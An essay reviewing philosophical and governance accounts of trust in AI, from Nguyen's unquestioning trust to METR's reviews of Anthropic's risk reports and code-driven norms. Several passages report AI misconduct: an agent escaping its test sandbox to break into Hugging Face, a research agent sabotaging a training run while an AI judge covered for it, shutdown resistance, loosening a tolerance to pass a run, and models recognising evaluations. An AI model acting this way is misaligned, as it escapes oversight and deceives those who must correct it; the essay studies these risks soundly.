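Ryan could reply that this is the rational account again and therefore only reliance. Even if he is right, the approach makes clear what evidence would justify depending on a system. Its more serious weakness is that past performance may not carry over to new cases. Suppose an app has given correct directions on 990 of 1,000 trips. If 20 of those trips were in the mountains and all ten errors happened there, the app fails on half its mountain trips despite an overall success rate of 99%. Anyone assessing the app has to know which past trips resemble the next one, which is hard to tell when the system is opaque.

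In *What is the model of trust for multi-agent systems?*, Durante (2010), who later helped to name the delegation problem, asks whether trust can exist between people and autonomous agents. Durante takes a socio-cognitive approach, which explains trust by the beliefs and goals of the person or agent who trusts, and compares two hypotheses. Under the first, people can only rely on artificial agents, because predictability is an absolute value in digital interaction and trust requires a human relationship. Under the second, trust in artificial agents is possible, predictability is a relative value, and a human relationship is unnecessary.

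Greater autonomy seems to support the view that an algorithm can be trusted, not only relied on. People can depend on a simple program much as they depend on a clock, but an AI agent that plans its own steps leaves them with more uncertainty, and Luhmann holds that trust is useful under uncertainty. Uncertainty alone does not justify speaking of trust, however, since dice are unpredictable too. Anyone who says that people can trust an autonomous agent has to explain what those people are counting on besides the agent's record.

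In another argument, Tavani and Jeff Buechner argue that people can trust a whole network, such as the one behind an eBay auction, without singling out its members, and that this trust can extend to the software in it. Ryan objects using their own example of an airline. A passenger can resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee, which suggests that the passenger trusted the airline as a whole and not each of its parts. If this trust does not extend to each employee, it need not extend to each program either.

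### Trust as not questioning

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen (not the Nguyen who wrote with Longin) argues that people can trust objects, not just rely on them. Nguyen notes that most philosophers have given up Baier's emphasis on goodwill, partly because a patient may trust a doctor for professionalism alone. But their replacements, such as responsiveness or commitment, still require the trusted party to be an agent. Nguyen thinks at least one form of trust is more basic. A toddler who eats whatever a parent offers surely trusts the parent, without attributing any commitment or benevolence to them.

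In this form, trusting something to do a job means having an attitude of not questioning that it will. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept that the thing will work and to deflect doubts about it, though strong enough evidence can still make them question it. For example, a novice climber hanging from a rope may worry about whether it will hold, while experienced climbers have fallen on ropes so often that they no longer think about them. Both rely on the rope, but only the experienced climber trusts it.

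Nguyen accepts that trust leaves people open to betrayal, and so has to explain how an object could betray anyone. He argues that people make trusted things part of their own thinking and acting, as they do with memory. Someone with a failing memory may feel betrayed by it, although memory never promised anything. People are merely annoyed when a shelf collapses, because they do not integrate shelves into their actions in this way, but they react much more sharply when a car's steering fails.

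In Nguyen's sense, the airport driver trusted her app if she took each turn without asking whether it was right. If she kept checking the directions against the road signs, she only relied on it. Luhmann uses the word in almost the opposite way, since he would call a driver who never thinks of another route confident rather than trusting. He and Nguyen could agree completely about her state of mind and still disagree about whether to call it trust.

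The weakest part of Nguyen's account is the idea that objects can betray us. The evidence is largely ordinary language, such as an earthquake survivor's account of "being betrayed by the ground", and Nguyen acknowledges that some will take this as metaphor. Even if it is, the two climbers still differ in attitude, and Nguyen cares more about that attitude than about the word for it. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) also holds that people can trust objects and their surroundings, but it describes a primitive stance that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. That description fits poorly with trust in a navigation app, which most people start using later in life.

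### Consequences that a machine cannot suffer

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) defines trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk. People can trust AI in this sense, but not on the same grounds as they trust each other. DeBardeleben gives the example of a physics simulation that keeps failing. A scientist could loosen a numerical tolerance so that the run finishes, which might hide a real error. But the scientist knows that this could damage their career, and that knowledge affects the decision.

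An AI agent can take the same shortcut. Engineers may later retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but it has no career to lose when it makes the choice. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. Better foresight does not remove the asymmetry, because an agent whose objective rewards finishing the run may choose a looser tolerance even when it predicts that doing so will hide an error. Liability gives the company a reason to be careful, but something still has to stop the bad run before it starts.

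DeBardeleben also discusses an incident from July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced exploitation and reduced its tendency to refuse. The incident shows how much harm a delegate can do by continuing to pursue its assigned goal, but it does not show whether fear of consequences would have stopped the agent.

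If Baier is right, sanctions are an odd foundation for trust, because a delegate who behaves well only out of fear is, like Potter's employer, someone to rely on rather than trust. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) likewise holds that people need trust where they cannot predict others, for instance because no system of sanctions exists. On both views, DeBardeleben has identified a reason why humans may be more reliable than machines, but not a reason to trust them.

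It is also unclear how much difference consequences make. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure they exert is often weak and does not estimate how much of people's good behaviour it explains. Training can make a system less likely to take a shortcut. DeBardeleben replies that training gives the system no stake in the outcome, but a principal may care more about whether the system takes the shortcut than about why. A personal stake probably matters most in situations that training did not cover, because the fear of dismissal can deter someone even when the temptation is unfamiliar.

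Engineers might one day give AI systems something to lose. DeBardeleben thinks this is possible but not obviously safer, since a system that wanted to keep running might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. Hadfield and Koh cite shutdown experiments that make this more than a theoretical worry.

### What follows for governance

If Ryan is right, regulators should speak of "reliable AI" and ask whether the organisations behind it deserve trust. This would make some disputes easier to settle. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, expects competent people with the same evidence to agree about reliability, though not about whom to trust. A regulator could require a navigation company to publish error rates for each type of road without deciding how drivers should feel about the app. After a failure, the regulator would question the company and give no weight to an apology generated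 by the app.

Little changes if Taddeo is right instead, because trust based on assessed performance requires the same evidence. Officials could still call a system "trustworthy" as long as they specified the task and conditions.

Nguyen's account of trust would make more difference. Published error rates help people who are deciding whether to depend on an app, but a driver who already trusts it has stopped asking that question. Telling her to stay alert is of limited use, since much of the app's value is that it frees her attention. The company can also change the app after she has stopped questioning it. Nguyen gives the example of Google Search, which guides what users pay attention to but may change how it works without their knowledge. Someone else then has to question the system, for instance by retesting it after each major update.

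The sceptics would be wrong in a stronger sense if a future system really could care about its users or deserve blame. Such a system would undercut Ryan's argument, but the company that deployed it would still be responsible for what it did, just as an employer is still responsible for what trustworthy staff do.

DeBardeleben mainly recommends that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor, a recommendation that holds whoever is right about the word "trust". Adding a second AI model may not be enough. In simulations by Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge that shared its objection declined to report the sabotage. DeBardeleben would also match the controls to the risk, so a program that only summarises logs would need far fewer controls than an agent that can change a simulation and submit it.

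## Are engineers, companies or the technical environment what people really trust?

Even if nobody can trust an app, the driver who missed her flight may have trusted someone or something behind it. D'Agostino and Durante suggest three candidates: the engineers and programmers, the technical environment as a whole, and her own ability to evaluate what the app does. Companies are not on their list but deserve the same scrutiny, because most drivers could name the company that makes their app but none of its programmers.

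### Engineers

A driver who trusts the engineers expects them to know their job, to test the app on awkward cases such as closed roads, and to speak up if they find a dangerous fault. In some professions the law backs such expectations. A doctor or lawyer who betrays a client, for example, can lose the right to practise. Professional bodies in computing also publish codes of ethics, but in most countries programmers don't need a licence to write navigation software, so they can't lose one for violating those codes. Trust in engineers is better justified when their employer lets them delay a release and protects them when they object, but the driver has no way of knowing whether the app's maker does either.

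Careful engineers can still produce a bad result together. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s. Suppose the council reported the road closure a day late and the supplier of traffic data passed the notice on overnight. A programmer had set the app to prefer the fastest route however old its data was, and a manager had removed a warning that testers found annoying. Each of them did something defensible, but together they sent drivers to a closed road, which nobody had decided to do.

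One of Nissenbaum's examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had faults, its designers had left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had, and operators had got used to frequent error messages. Nissenbaum did not conclude that nobody was responsible, but involving so many people makes trust difficult even before anything goes wrong, because a patient cannot tell whose care she is relying on.

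AI systems now do some of the engineering. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into its products. People who trust Anthropic's engineers are therefore largely trusting them to supervise another delegate, Claude.

A more modest view of what engineers owe people comes from Desmond, in *Engineering Trustworthiness in the Online Environment*, who compares algorithm engineering to environmental engineering. Desmond starts from the difference between trust and control. Air pressure moves the needle of a barometer, but a request for a lift from the airport does not move a friend in the same way, because the friend decides whether to come. (A dictator's chauffeur hardly gets to decide, so Desmond does not count that relationship as trust.)

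People on online platforms have to judge many others who can mislead them. Twitter users posted almost 6,000 messages a second in 2014, and scientists published about 8,500 articles a day in 2022. No reader can work out which of these to believe, or even which to look at more closely. Algorithms make that selection, much as editors and librarians do for books.

On this view, engineers should make the online environment a place where people can judge for themselves whom to trust, rather than try to make anyone trust anything. An online shop's engineers might, for example, mark which reviewers had bought the product and leave customers to decide whom to believe. Desmond places such work in a tradition that goes back to the irrigation dykes of ancient Mesopotamia, which protected farmers against variations in rainfall.

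The comparison gives engineers a sensible purpose, but success is harder to measure online than in irrigation. Farmers can see whether water reaches their fields, whereas people disagree about which conditions help them judge well. Dyke builders also had no reason to prefer floods, while engineers at a platform that relies on attention may have to choose between good conditions for trust and the outrage that, as Desmond notes, algorithms have made more visible, and their choice depends a good deal on their employer.

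### Companies

In some ways a company is easier to trust than an engineer. It can make binding promises, pay compensation and outlast any of its employees. Users expect it to protect their data, correct faults and not use its algorithms against them. They have good reason to expect this to the extent that the company would face lawsuits or fines, or lose customers, if it failed them.

In *Mediated trust*, Bodó (2021) doubts that technology companies face enough of this pressure. Many of these companies now produce trust between other people. For example, travellers rent rooms from strangers because a platform has checked the owners' identities and collected reviews. Bodó calls such technologies trust mediators and asks why anyone should trust them.

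Bodó explains that older institutions earned trust by organising distrust through audits, checks and balances, oversight and insurance, which detect breaches of trust, punish them and compensate for the damage. With these safeguards, a saver can trust a bank without believing that bankers are good people. Technology companies mostly operate outside such safeguards. Many consciously resist regulation, and most of the institutions that might restrain them are national, while the platforms are global. Bodó concludes that at best people cannot establish whether trust mediators are trustworthy, and at worst they have no reason to trust them.

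That conclusion now looks a little too bleak, at least in Europe. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. This requirement is an example of organised distrust, although the platforms choose their own auditors.

A company may also benefit from trust that something else earned. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that social media algorithms have pushed aside social processes that gave people good reasons for their beliefs. In one example, a woman believes that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election because he said so on Twitter and many posts in her feed agreed. The official result depends on a long series of rules about who may vote, how polling stations work, how officials count the ballots and who announces the outcome, and people have adjusted those rules over time when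 they failed. The woman instead uses her feed to establish who won, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

The essay therefore asks whether an algorithm suits the task its owner says it is for, and whether it has displaced an older process for the same task. Deleting bad posts, which the essay compares to whack-a-mole, addresses neither question. The essay accepts that displacement isn't always a loss, since older processes can be prejudiced or careless, and people can now find a good restaurant without depending on a handful of published critics.

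The law could give users a firmer claim on companies. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that online companies that collect personal data should count as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who must act in a client's interests because the client depends on them, tells them private things and cannot easily check their work. Balkin thinks users are in a similar position with large online companies, so the companies should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's. A navigation company with a duty of loyalty could still show advertisements, but it presumably could not send drivers on a longer route because a restaurant along it had paid for the traffic.

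Lina Khan and David Pozen object to this proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Unlike doctors, many online companies make most of their money by selling access to their users' attention and data, so real loyalty to users would conflict with their business. The companies' directors also have duties to shareholders. Khan and Pozen fear that the idea will distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as reducing the power of dominant platforms. Balkin replied that a duty to shareholders never allows a company to break the law, so a statute could require companies to put users first.

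The reply deals with the shareholders but not really with the business model. Courts would have to either forbid much targeted advertising or interpret loyalty so loosely that little changed. Users would also need a way to find out when a company had been disloyal.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside reviewers are one way to find out. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its own models. In the August 2026 report, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, also read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November.

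*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

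The wording mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The public statement was not false, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. In November, METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is as true of 1.2 as of 1.97, and the public could not tell which was closer to the real figure. Someone who reads only what a company publishes can spot a contradiction but will rarely notice a misleading emphasis.

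METR's access was unusually good. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for more than eleven weeks, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it depended on the company's records and staff.

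The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Readers who don't want to rely on Anthropic's word therefore have to rely on METR's, and METR itself thought they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

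METR has given people some reason to trust it. It told readers where redactions mattered, and it has criticised Anthropic before. Anthropic's February report had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

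But METR also needs the companies' cooperation. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have provided access and tokens, meaning use of their models. The terms can also be strict. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a right of veto makes even a favourable review less informative, because the public would never see a review that the company had blocked.

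In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a fairly kind view of the August report, crediting the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outside reviewers can check for such omissions only while the company gives them access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written after the November assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers with a subpoena would not need the company's permission, though they would probably still need people like METR's staff to interpret what they got.

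### The technical environment

The driver's app depends on satellites, phone networks, map suppliers, road authorities and the software on her phone. She probably could not list them all, but she expects the whole arrangement to work today as it did yesterday.

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the sociologist Anthony Giddens described people's dependence on "expert systems", his term for the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise their surroundings (not the computer programs of the same name). Someone who climbs the stairs at home depends on architects' and builders' knowledge that she doesn't have herself. She has some grounds for trusting it, since stairs rarely collapse and inspectors check new buildings.

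Giddens also thought that people gain or lose trust in such systems at "access points", where they meet the system's representatives. A relaxed cabin crew, for instance, reassures nervous passengers. Bodó notes that Giddens did not consider how digital technology affects such systems of trust. The driver never meets anyone from the mapping industry. If a navigation app has an access point at all, it is the screen, where a map with month-old data looks just as smooth as a current one.

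Dowding and Taylor want people to have better grounds than this for trusting algorithms. They distinguish dyadic trust, which depends on the two parties to a relationship, from institution-based trust. When a customer buys a coffee from a stranger, food safety standards, fair trading laws and competition from other cafés give the barista's employer reasons to serve a drinkable one, so the customer doesn't have to rely only on the barista's character. Airline passengers depend on institutions in the same way, with far more at stake.

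Dowding and Taylor would build similar institutions around algorithms. Competition law would help keep several algorithms on the market so that people could choose between them. Certification bodies, reviewers and paid advisers would evaluate them. Governments could guarantee access for auditors and make companies publish basic performance figures. Users would not need to know much. Dowding and Taylor expect them to take shortcuts like those of the many voters who know little about policy and follow better-informed friends or a party that has earned their trust. Users could also compare their results with those of people who use a rival system.

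Dowding and Taylor acknowledge that the comparison with airlines is imperfect, because experts understand aircraft but no expert fully understands a large neural network. They reply that an auditor has to evaluate the system, not explain it. They model such an audit on an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent American employers identical fictional CVs under different names. Applicants with stereotypically white names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with stereotypically black names. The experiment revealed discrimination that no employer would have admitted. An auditor could test a navigation app similarly, by requesting the same journey from many accounts that differ in a single respect, or by sending cars along the recommended route and its alternatives on the same morning.

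An audit like this measures how well an app serves drivers in general. A particular driver may want to know whether it suits her, and she may care more about avoiding narrow lanes than saving time. Dowding and Taylor suggest showing users what other algorithms would have decided for them.

Dowding and Taylor are more optimistic about who will pay. Where an algorithm harms its own users, they expect the users' demand for information to support a market in evaluations. But companies often pay the auditors and certifiers who judge them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them, and many of those securities later failed. Dowding and Taylor say a third party must be impartial as well as informed and competent, but a market does not guarantee impartiality. They do not claim a complete solution, and they expect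 the institutions to develop gradually.

The proposal also assumes a choice that many people do not have. A courier whose employer insists on one app cannot stop using it, and a driver who changes apps will still depend on the same satellites and probably on some of the same traffic data. Whether this dependence counts as trust varies with the definition. Luhmann would call it confidence at most, because he thinks trust requires an alternative. Giddens uses "trust" more loosely, but he too describes much trust in expert systems as tacit acceptance of circumstances that leave people few alternatives. In Nguyen's sense, the courier trusts the app if he has stopped questioning it, whether or not he could stop using it.

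When people cannot opt out of a system, it is safer to say that they depend on it than that they trust it, mainly because companies and governments like to cite the number of users as evidence of public trust. That number doesn't distinguish people who chose an app from people who must use it. Counting how many stay once they have a real alternative would be more informative.

### One's own ability to check

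The driver might instead be trusting herself to notice when the app is wrong. Some philosophers have argued that web users cannot do this responsibly because they cannot see how its services produce their results. Dahl (2018), in *Appraising black-boxed technology*, replies that people can acquire good reasons without looking inside the technology. Dahl identifies four kinds: individual understanding, expert testimony, testing through experience, and social vetting, which draws on what other people have found.

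Dahl was writing about web services in 2018. An AI agent is a harder test for the four methods because it acts as well as informs. Suppose a firm with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 wants an agent built on this model to check and pay suppliers' invoices. What could the firm's accountant find out for herself?

She cannot inspect the model, but she can still use her individual understanding. She may know that language models sometimes misread unusual layouts and may follow instructions hidden in a document. From this she can work out which invoices to watch, such as those from new suppliers, but not how often the agent will go wrong.

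For expert testimony she could turn to METR, which assessed the model before its release. METR (2026) relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. METR disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. But the assessment covered the model's ability to do AI research. The agent may also be good at handling invoices, but METR did not test that, so she needs either another expert or a test of her own.

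Testing through experience can give her numbers. If she checks 300 randomly chosen invoices by hand and finds no error, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, since an agent that erred on 1% of invoices would have only a 5% chance of getting 300 right:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

With an error rate just under 1%, a firm that handles 20,000 invoices a year could still make almost 200 wrong payments. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 invoices without finding a mistake. The result would apply only to the version of the agent that was tested and to invoices like those in the sample, and a fraudster who studied the agent would send a different kind.

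The agent might also behave differently during a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. The accountant can reduce this problem by checking real payments after the agent prepares them but before the money leaves the account.

Social vetting lets her draw on more cases than she could check alone. If 30 similar firms have each checked 300 invoices, they have checked 9,000 between them. But firms may keep quiet about embarrassing losses, and those that speak up may be reporting impressions instead of counts. Impressions can also be far from what matters. According to Brinsa, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. Both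 figures could be right, because they measure different things. Similarly, an accountant who hears that an agent makes everyone faster still doesn't know whether it pays the right people.

Dahl is right that people can learn a lot about a system without looking inside it. For the accountant, hand checks are the most useful of the four methods, but they also take the most effort. Expert testimony and social vetting take less, but they rely on other people's honesty and competence. Her ability to check the system therefore depends largely on how well she judges whom to believe.

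In the special issue that D'Agostino and Durante edited, Paul de Laat asks whether transparency can restore accountability for decisions by machine learning. He considers four objections to complete openness: publishing the data can violate people's privacy, publishing the algorithm lets people game it, companies may lose their competitive edge, and the public may not understand what companies publish.

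De Laat wants engineers to make algorithmic decisions easier to understand, but concludes that for now only oversight bodies should get full transparency. This transparency makes a company answer to an overseer, but it helps the accountant only if she trusts the overseer. METR's work at Anthropic came fairly close to this arrangement because a small group saw far more than the public did, with the important difference that Anthropic had invited METR.

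### Which trust can people withdraw?

People can withdraw some of these kinds of trust much more easily than others. The driver cannot withdraw her trust from the engineers alone, because she does not know who they are and they would not notice. Their employer can do it for her, for instance by requiring a second engineer to approve every change, though this takes some staff time and slows releases.

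A customer can withdraw trust from a company by leaving. Replacing a navigation app takes a few minutes, but someone who leaves a social network loses touch with contacts who stay, and the accountant's firm would have to repeat its 3,000 checks with a new model. The harder it is to leave, the more a company can disappoint its customers before they go. The company may learn little when one driver leaves, but losing a large business customer might prompt it to ask why. METR can withdraw its trust publicly by declining to endorse a company's conclusions, though it might then lose the access its work requires.

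Hardly anyone can leave the technical environment, but people can still distrust it in Bodó's sense, by limiting the risks of a relationship they cannot avoid. The driver can set off for the airport an hour earlier, and the accountant can hold back large payments until a colleague has approved them. These precautions take time on every trip and every large payment, even when nothing goes wrong. If a public body tested the apps and published the results, many drivers could safely set off a little later.

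People who stop trusting their own judgement to check something still need some of that judgement to choose whom to rely on instead. For example, an accountant can stop checking invoices and leave them all to an outside auditor, but she still has to choose the auditor.

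## How can delegation freeze relationships between people?

Depending on a system can also change how people deal with one another. D'Agostino and Durante warn that delegation may "freeze human relationships", but they do not explain how, adding only a general fear of technology "isolating humans behind their screens and digital delegates". Other writers describe mechanisms that could have this effect, though few use the word "freeze". Programs can fix norms that people used to adjust case by case, forecasts can help produce the behaviour they predict, and many people can take the same advice.

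We can call a relationship frozen when the people in it can no longer easily change its terms, even though they or their circumstances have changed. A couple who have eaten out every Friday for forty years have a stable relationship, but it isn't frozen if they could switch to Saturdays.

### Norms fixed in code

D'Agostino and Durante's worry about technological normativity suggests one way delegation could freeze relationships. They fear that building norms into machines leaves less room for social reflexivity, their term for the public interpretation, discussion and evaluation of norms.

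*Digisprudence* (Diver, 2022) takes an example from the legal theorist Zenon Bańkowski, in which a library limits how many books people can borrow and for how long. When a librarian applies these rules, a student who falls ill before an exam can explain the problem and may get another week. If the library switches to ebooks that delete themselves on the due date, the student loses the book whatever the reason for needing more time. The rule no longer sets out what borrowers ought to do and merely describes what will happen.

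Diver calls this "computational legalism". Legalism means following rules as written without thinking about them, and code goes further because it applies the rule without leaving anyone room to interpret it. The program takes into account only the circumstances its designer included, so illness makes no difference if the designer did not think of it. The student and the librarian also lose a chance to negotiate, and the library may lose its best way to learn that the loan period is too short at exam time.

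Designers can leave room for exceptions. For example, a person who checks a speed camera's photographs can cancel a fine if the speeding vehicle was an ambulance. Diver stresses that including such a check is a design choice, and that a fully automatic system is technically possible.

In *Legal and Technological Normativity*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2008) compares how laws and devices constrain people. She uses "technological normativity" more broadly than D'Agostino and Durante do, to cover any way a device invites, enforces, inhibits or rules out behaviour, whether or not anybody intended it. She borrows the distinction between regulative and constitutive rules from legal theory. A regulative rule governs something people can do anyway, so a driver who breaks the speed limit is still driving. A constitutive rule determines whether the thing happens at all, so a couple who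 do not register their marriage are not married.

Devices can be regulative or constitutive. A display of a household's electricity use is regulative, because the family can ignore it. A house that blocks the washing machine for the rest of the day is constitutive. Written law can only forbid a tired person to drive, but a car that detects fatigue can stop them by cutting its own engine. Hildebrandt concludes that such technology needs democratic legitimacy, as legislation does, and that the people who will live with a device should have a say while engineers are still developing it.

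*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) comes closest to describing freezing. Hildebrandt argues that rules written in code freeze the future, because they cannot adapt to unforeseen circumstances, and scale up the past, because they rest on earlier decisions. One of her examples is a car insurance contract that automatically raises the premium when the car detects a set level of fatigue or risky driving. Under a written contract, the driver and the insurer could argue about whether braking hard to avoid a child counts as risky, but whoever set the threshold in the coded contract has already settled that question. The driver may still be able to go to court, and Hildebrandt expects many people would.

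Some legal theorists dispute this account. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, say that Hildebrandt's use of "normativity" is not widely accepted. Roger Brownsword, for example, holds that code that removes a choice is not normative, because it no longer tells people what they ought to do. If satellite navigation keeps a golf cart on the path, the driver has to consider only where the cart can go, not where it ought to go. Ződi and Bódig agree that the law is changing but warn against exaggerating how new this is.

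Whether people can still get the rule changed matters more than the choice of word. Golfers who cannot drive on the grass can complain to the club. A rigid rule may even provoke more discussion than a flexible one, as the scoring of unemployed people did in Austria and Poland. Technological normativity reduces social reflexivity mainly when people do not notice the rule or have nobody to complain to.

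Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in *Algorithmic governance*, examine how algorithms have changed the handling of speeding, disinformation and sharing. A police officer who stops a speeding car can listen to the driver before deciding what to do. In Britain and Cyprus, automated systems read the number plate and a fine goes to the car's owner, who can contest it afterwards. Facebook and Twitter staff used to investigate posts after users reported them. Both companies later had algorithms filter or flag content under rules set in advance, and Facebook ended up blocking campaigners who were trying to expose racist language.

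Gritsenko and Wood find the largest change in sharing. Someone who needed a lift might once have asked a colleague and returned the favour later. With Uber, a program finds a driver and sets the price, and a star rating replaces a friend's recommendation. Gritsenko and Wood conclude that people come to depend less on one another and more on the technical system. Platforms such as Freegle, where people give away things they no longer need, preserve more of the old relationship because members arrange the exchange among themselves.

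Gritsenko and Wood chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so they show how algorithms can reduce discretion but not how often they do. Without Uber, many passengers would have called a taxi rather than a colleague. Uber seems to replace relationships more than it freezes them, and some people will be glad not to owe anyone a favour. The speeding fine and the ebook are better examples of freezing, because the driver must still deal with the police and the student with the library, but on terms that neither side can adjust at the time.

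### Forecasts that produce what they predict

Suppose a social network forecasts how often two friends will react to each other's posts in a month, and uses the forecast to decide how many of those posts to show them. If it showed them only a basic selection, they would react 10 times. For every two reactions it forecasts, it shows enough extra posts to produce one more. If the forecast is p, the average number of reactions is

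$$y = 10 + 0.5p$$

The network first forecasts 0 reactions and records 10. It then retrains its model every month, which here means forecasting whatever it recorded the month before. A forecast of 10 leads to 15 reactions, a forecast of 15 leads to 17.5, and the numbers settle at 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. From then on the forecast is right every month. The network's engineers might think they have measured how close the friends are, but the forecast causes half of the reactions.

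Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a model performatively stable. It has the smallest possible error on the behaviour it brings about, so retraining no longer changes it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes such predictions as calibrated to the outcomes they induce rather than to past data.

Perdomo and colleagues also work out when repeated retraining reaches a stable point. The measure of error has to be smooth and strongly convex, which means that it curves like a bowl and has a single lowest point, and the forecast must not influence behaviour too much. If ε is the strength of that influence, β measures how smooth the error is (a lower β means smoother) and γ measures how strongly the bowl curves, the condition is

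$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The friends' case uses squared error, which makes γ and β equal, so ε has to be below 1. It is 0.5. If it were 1.1, the forecasts would rise every month until the friends ran out of time. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes later work that extends such results to several models retraining at once and to people who influence one another through a network.

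The numbers can settle without freezing, however. If the network had started with a forecast of 40, the numbers would have fallen to 30, then 25, and still ended at 20. If the friends grew closer, so that they would react 15 times to the basic selection, the forecast would rise to 30. The forecast overstates their friendship but still changes with it.

With a small change to the example, the friends get stuck at a low number of reactions. Suppose the network hides their posts whenever it forecasts fewer than 8 reactions a month, and they react only twice a month when the posts are hidden. One of them spends a month in hospital, and they react 3 times. The network forecasts 3 and hides the posts, so the next month it records 2 reactions, and it forecasts 2 from then on. Another pair who are just as fond of each other, but had no such month, stay at 20. Both forecasts are accurate, and the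 difference between them is entirely due to one bad month.

The friends may make this worse themselves. Hildebrandt draws on double contingency, an idea from Luhmann and the sociologist Talcott Parsons that people act partly on their expectations of how others will interpret them. A friend who stops seeing the other's posts may take the silence for coldness and stop phoning too. But people can resist a forecast once they know about it, so Hildebrandt thinks predictions can increase uncertainty instead of reducing it.

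While the forecast is still changing, the network could measure its own influence. In the original example, the reactions rose by 5 and then by 2.5, so the feedback strength is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that two consecutive updates can also reveal the feedback strength in a more general setting, if the training includes a suitable penalty on large values. It also finds that, with suitable adjustments, retraining can pick out the part of people's behaviour that does not depend on the model, even when the model's influence is strong. Once the forecast has settled at 20, there are no changes left to compare, so the network has to rely on its early records or disturb the system on purpose.

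### Many people taking similar advice

Language models may create a similar loop on a larger scale. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "AI delegation" only when someone bases a consequential decision on a model's answer with little checking, comparison or independent thought. Signing a prenuptial agreement because a chatbot recommended it would probably count, but asking the chatbot what one is would not.

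In the loop they describe, models learn from what people write, people act on the models' advice, and later models learn from those people. Developers can filter machine-written text out of their training data, but not the influence that earlier models had on the people who wrote the rest.

The best evidence so far concerns writing. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), whom Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite, asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. Using different models may not solve this problem. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different models gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were about either rivers or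 weavers.

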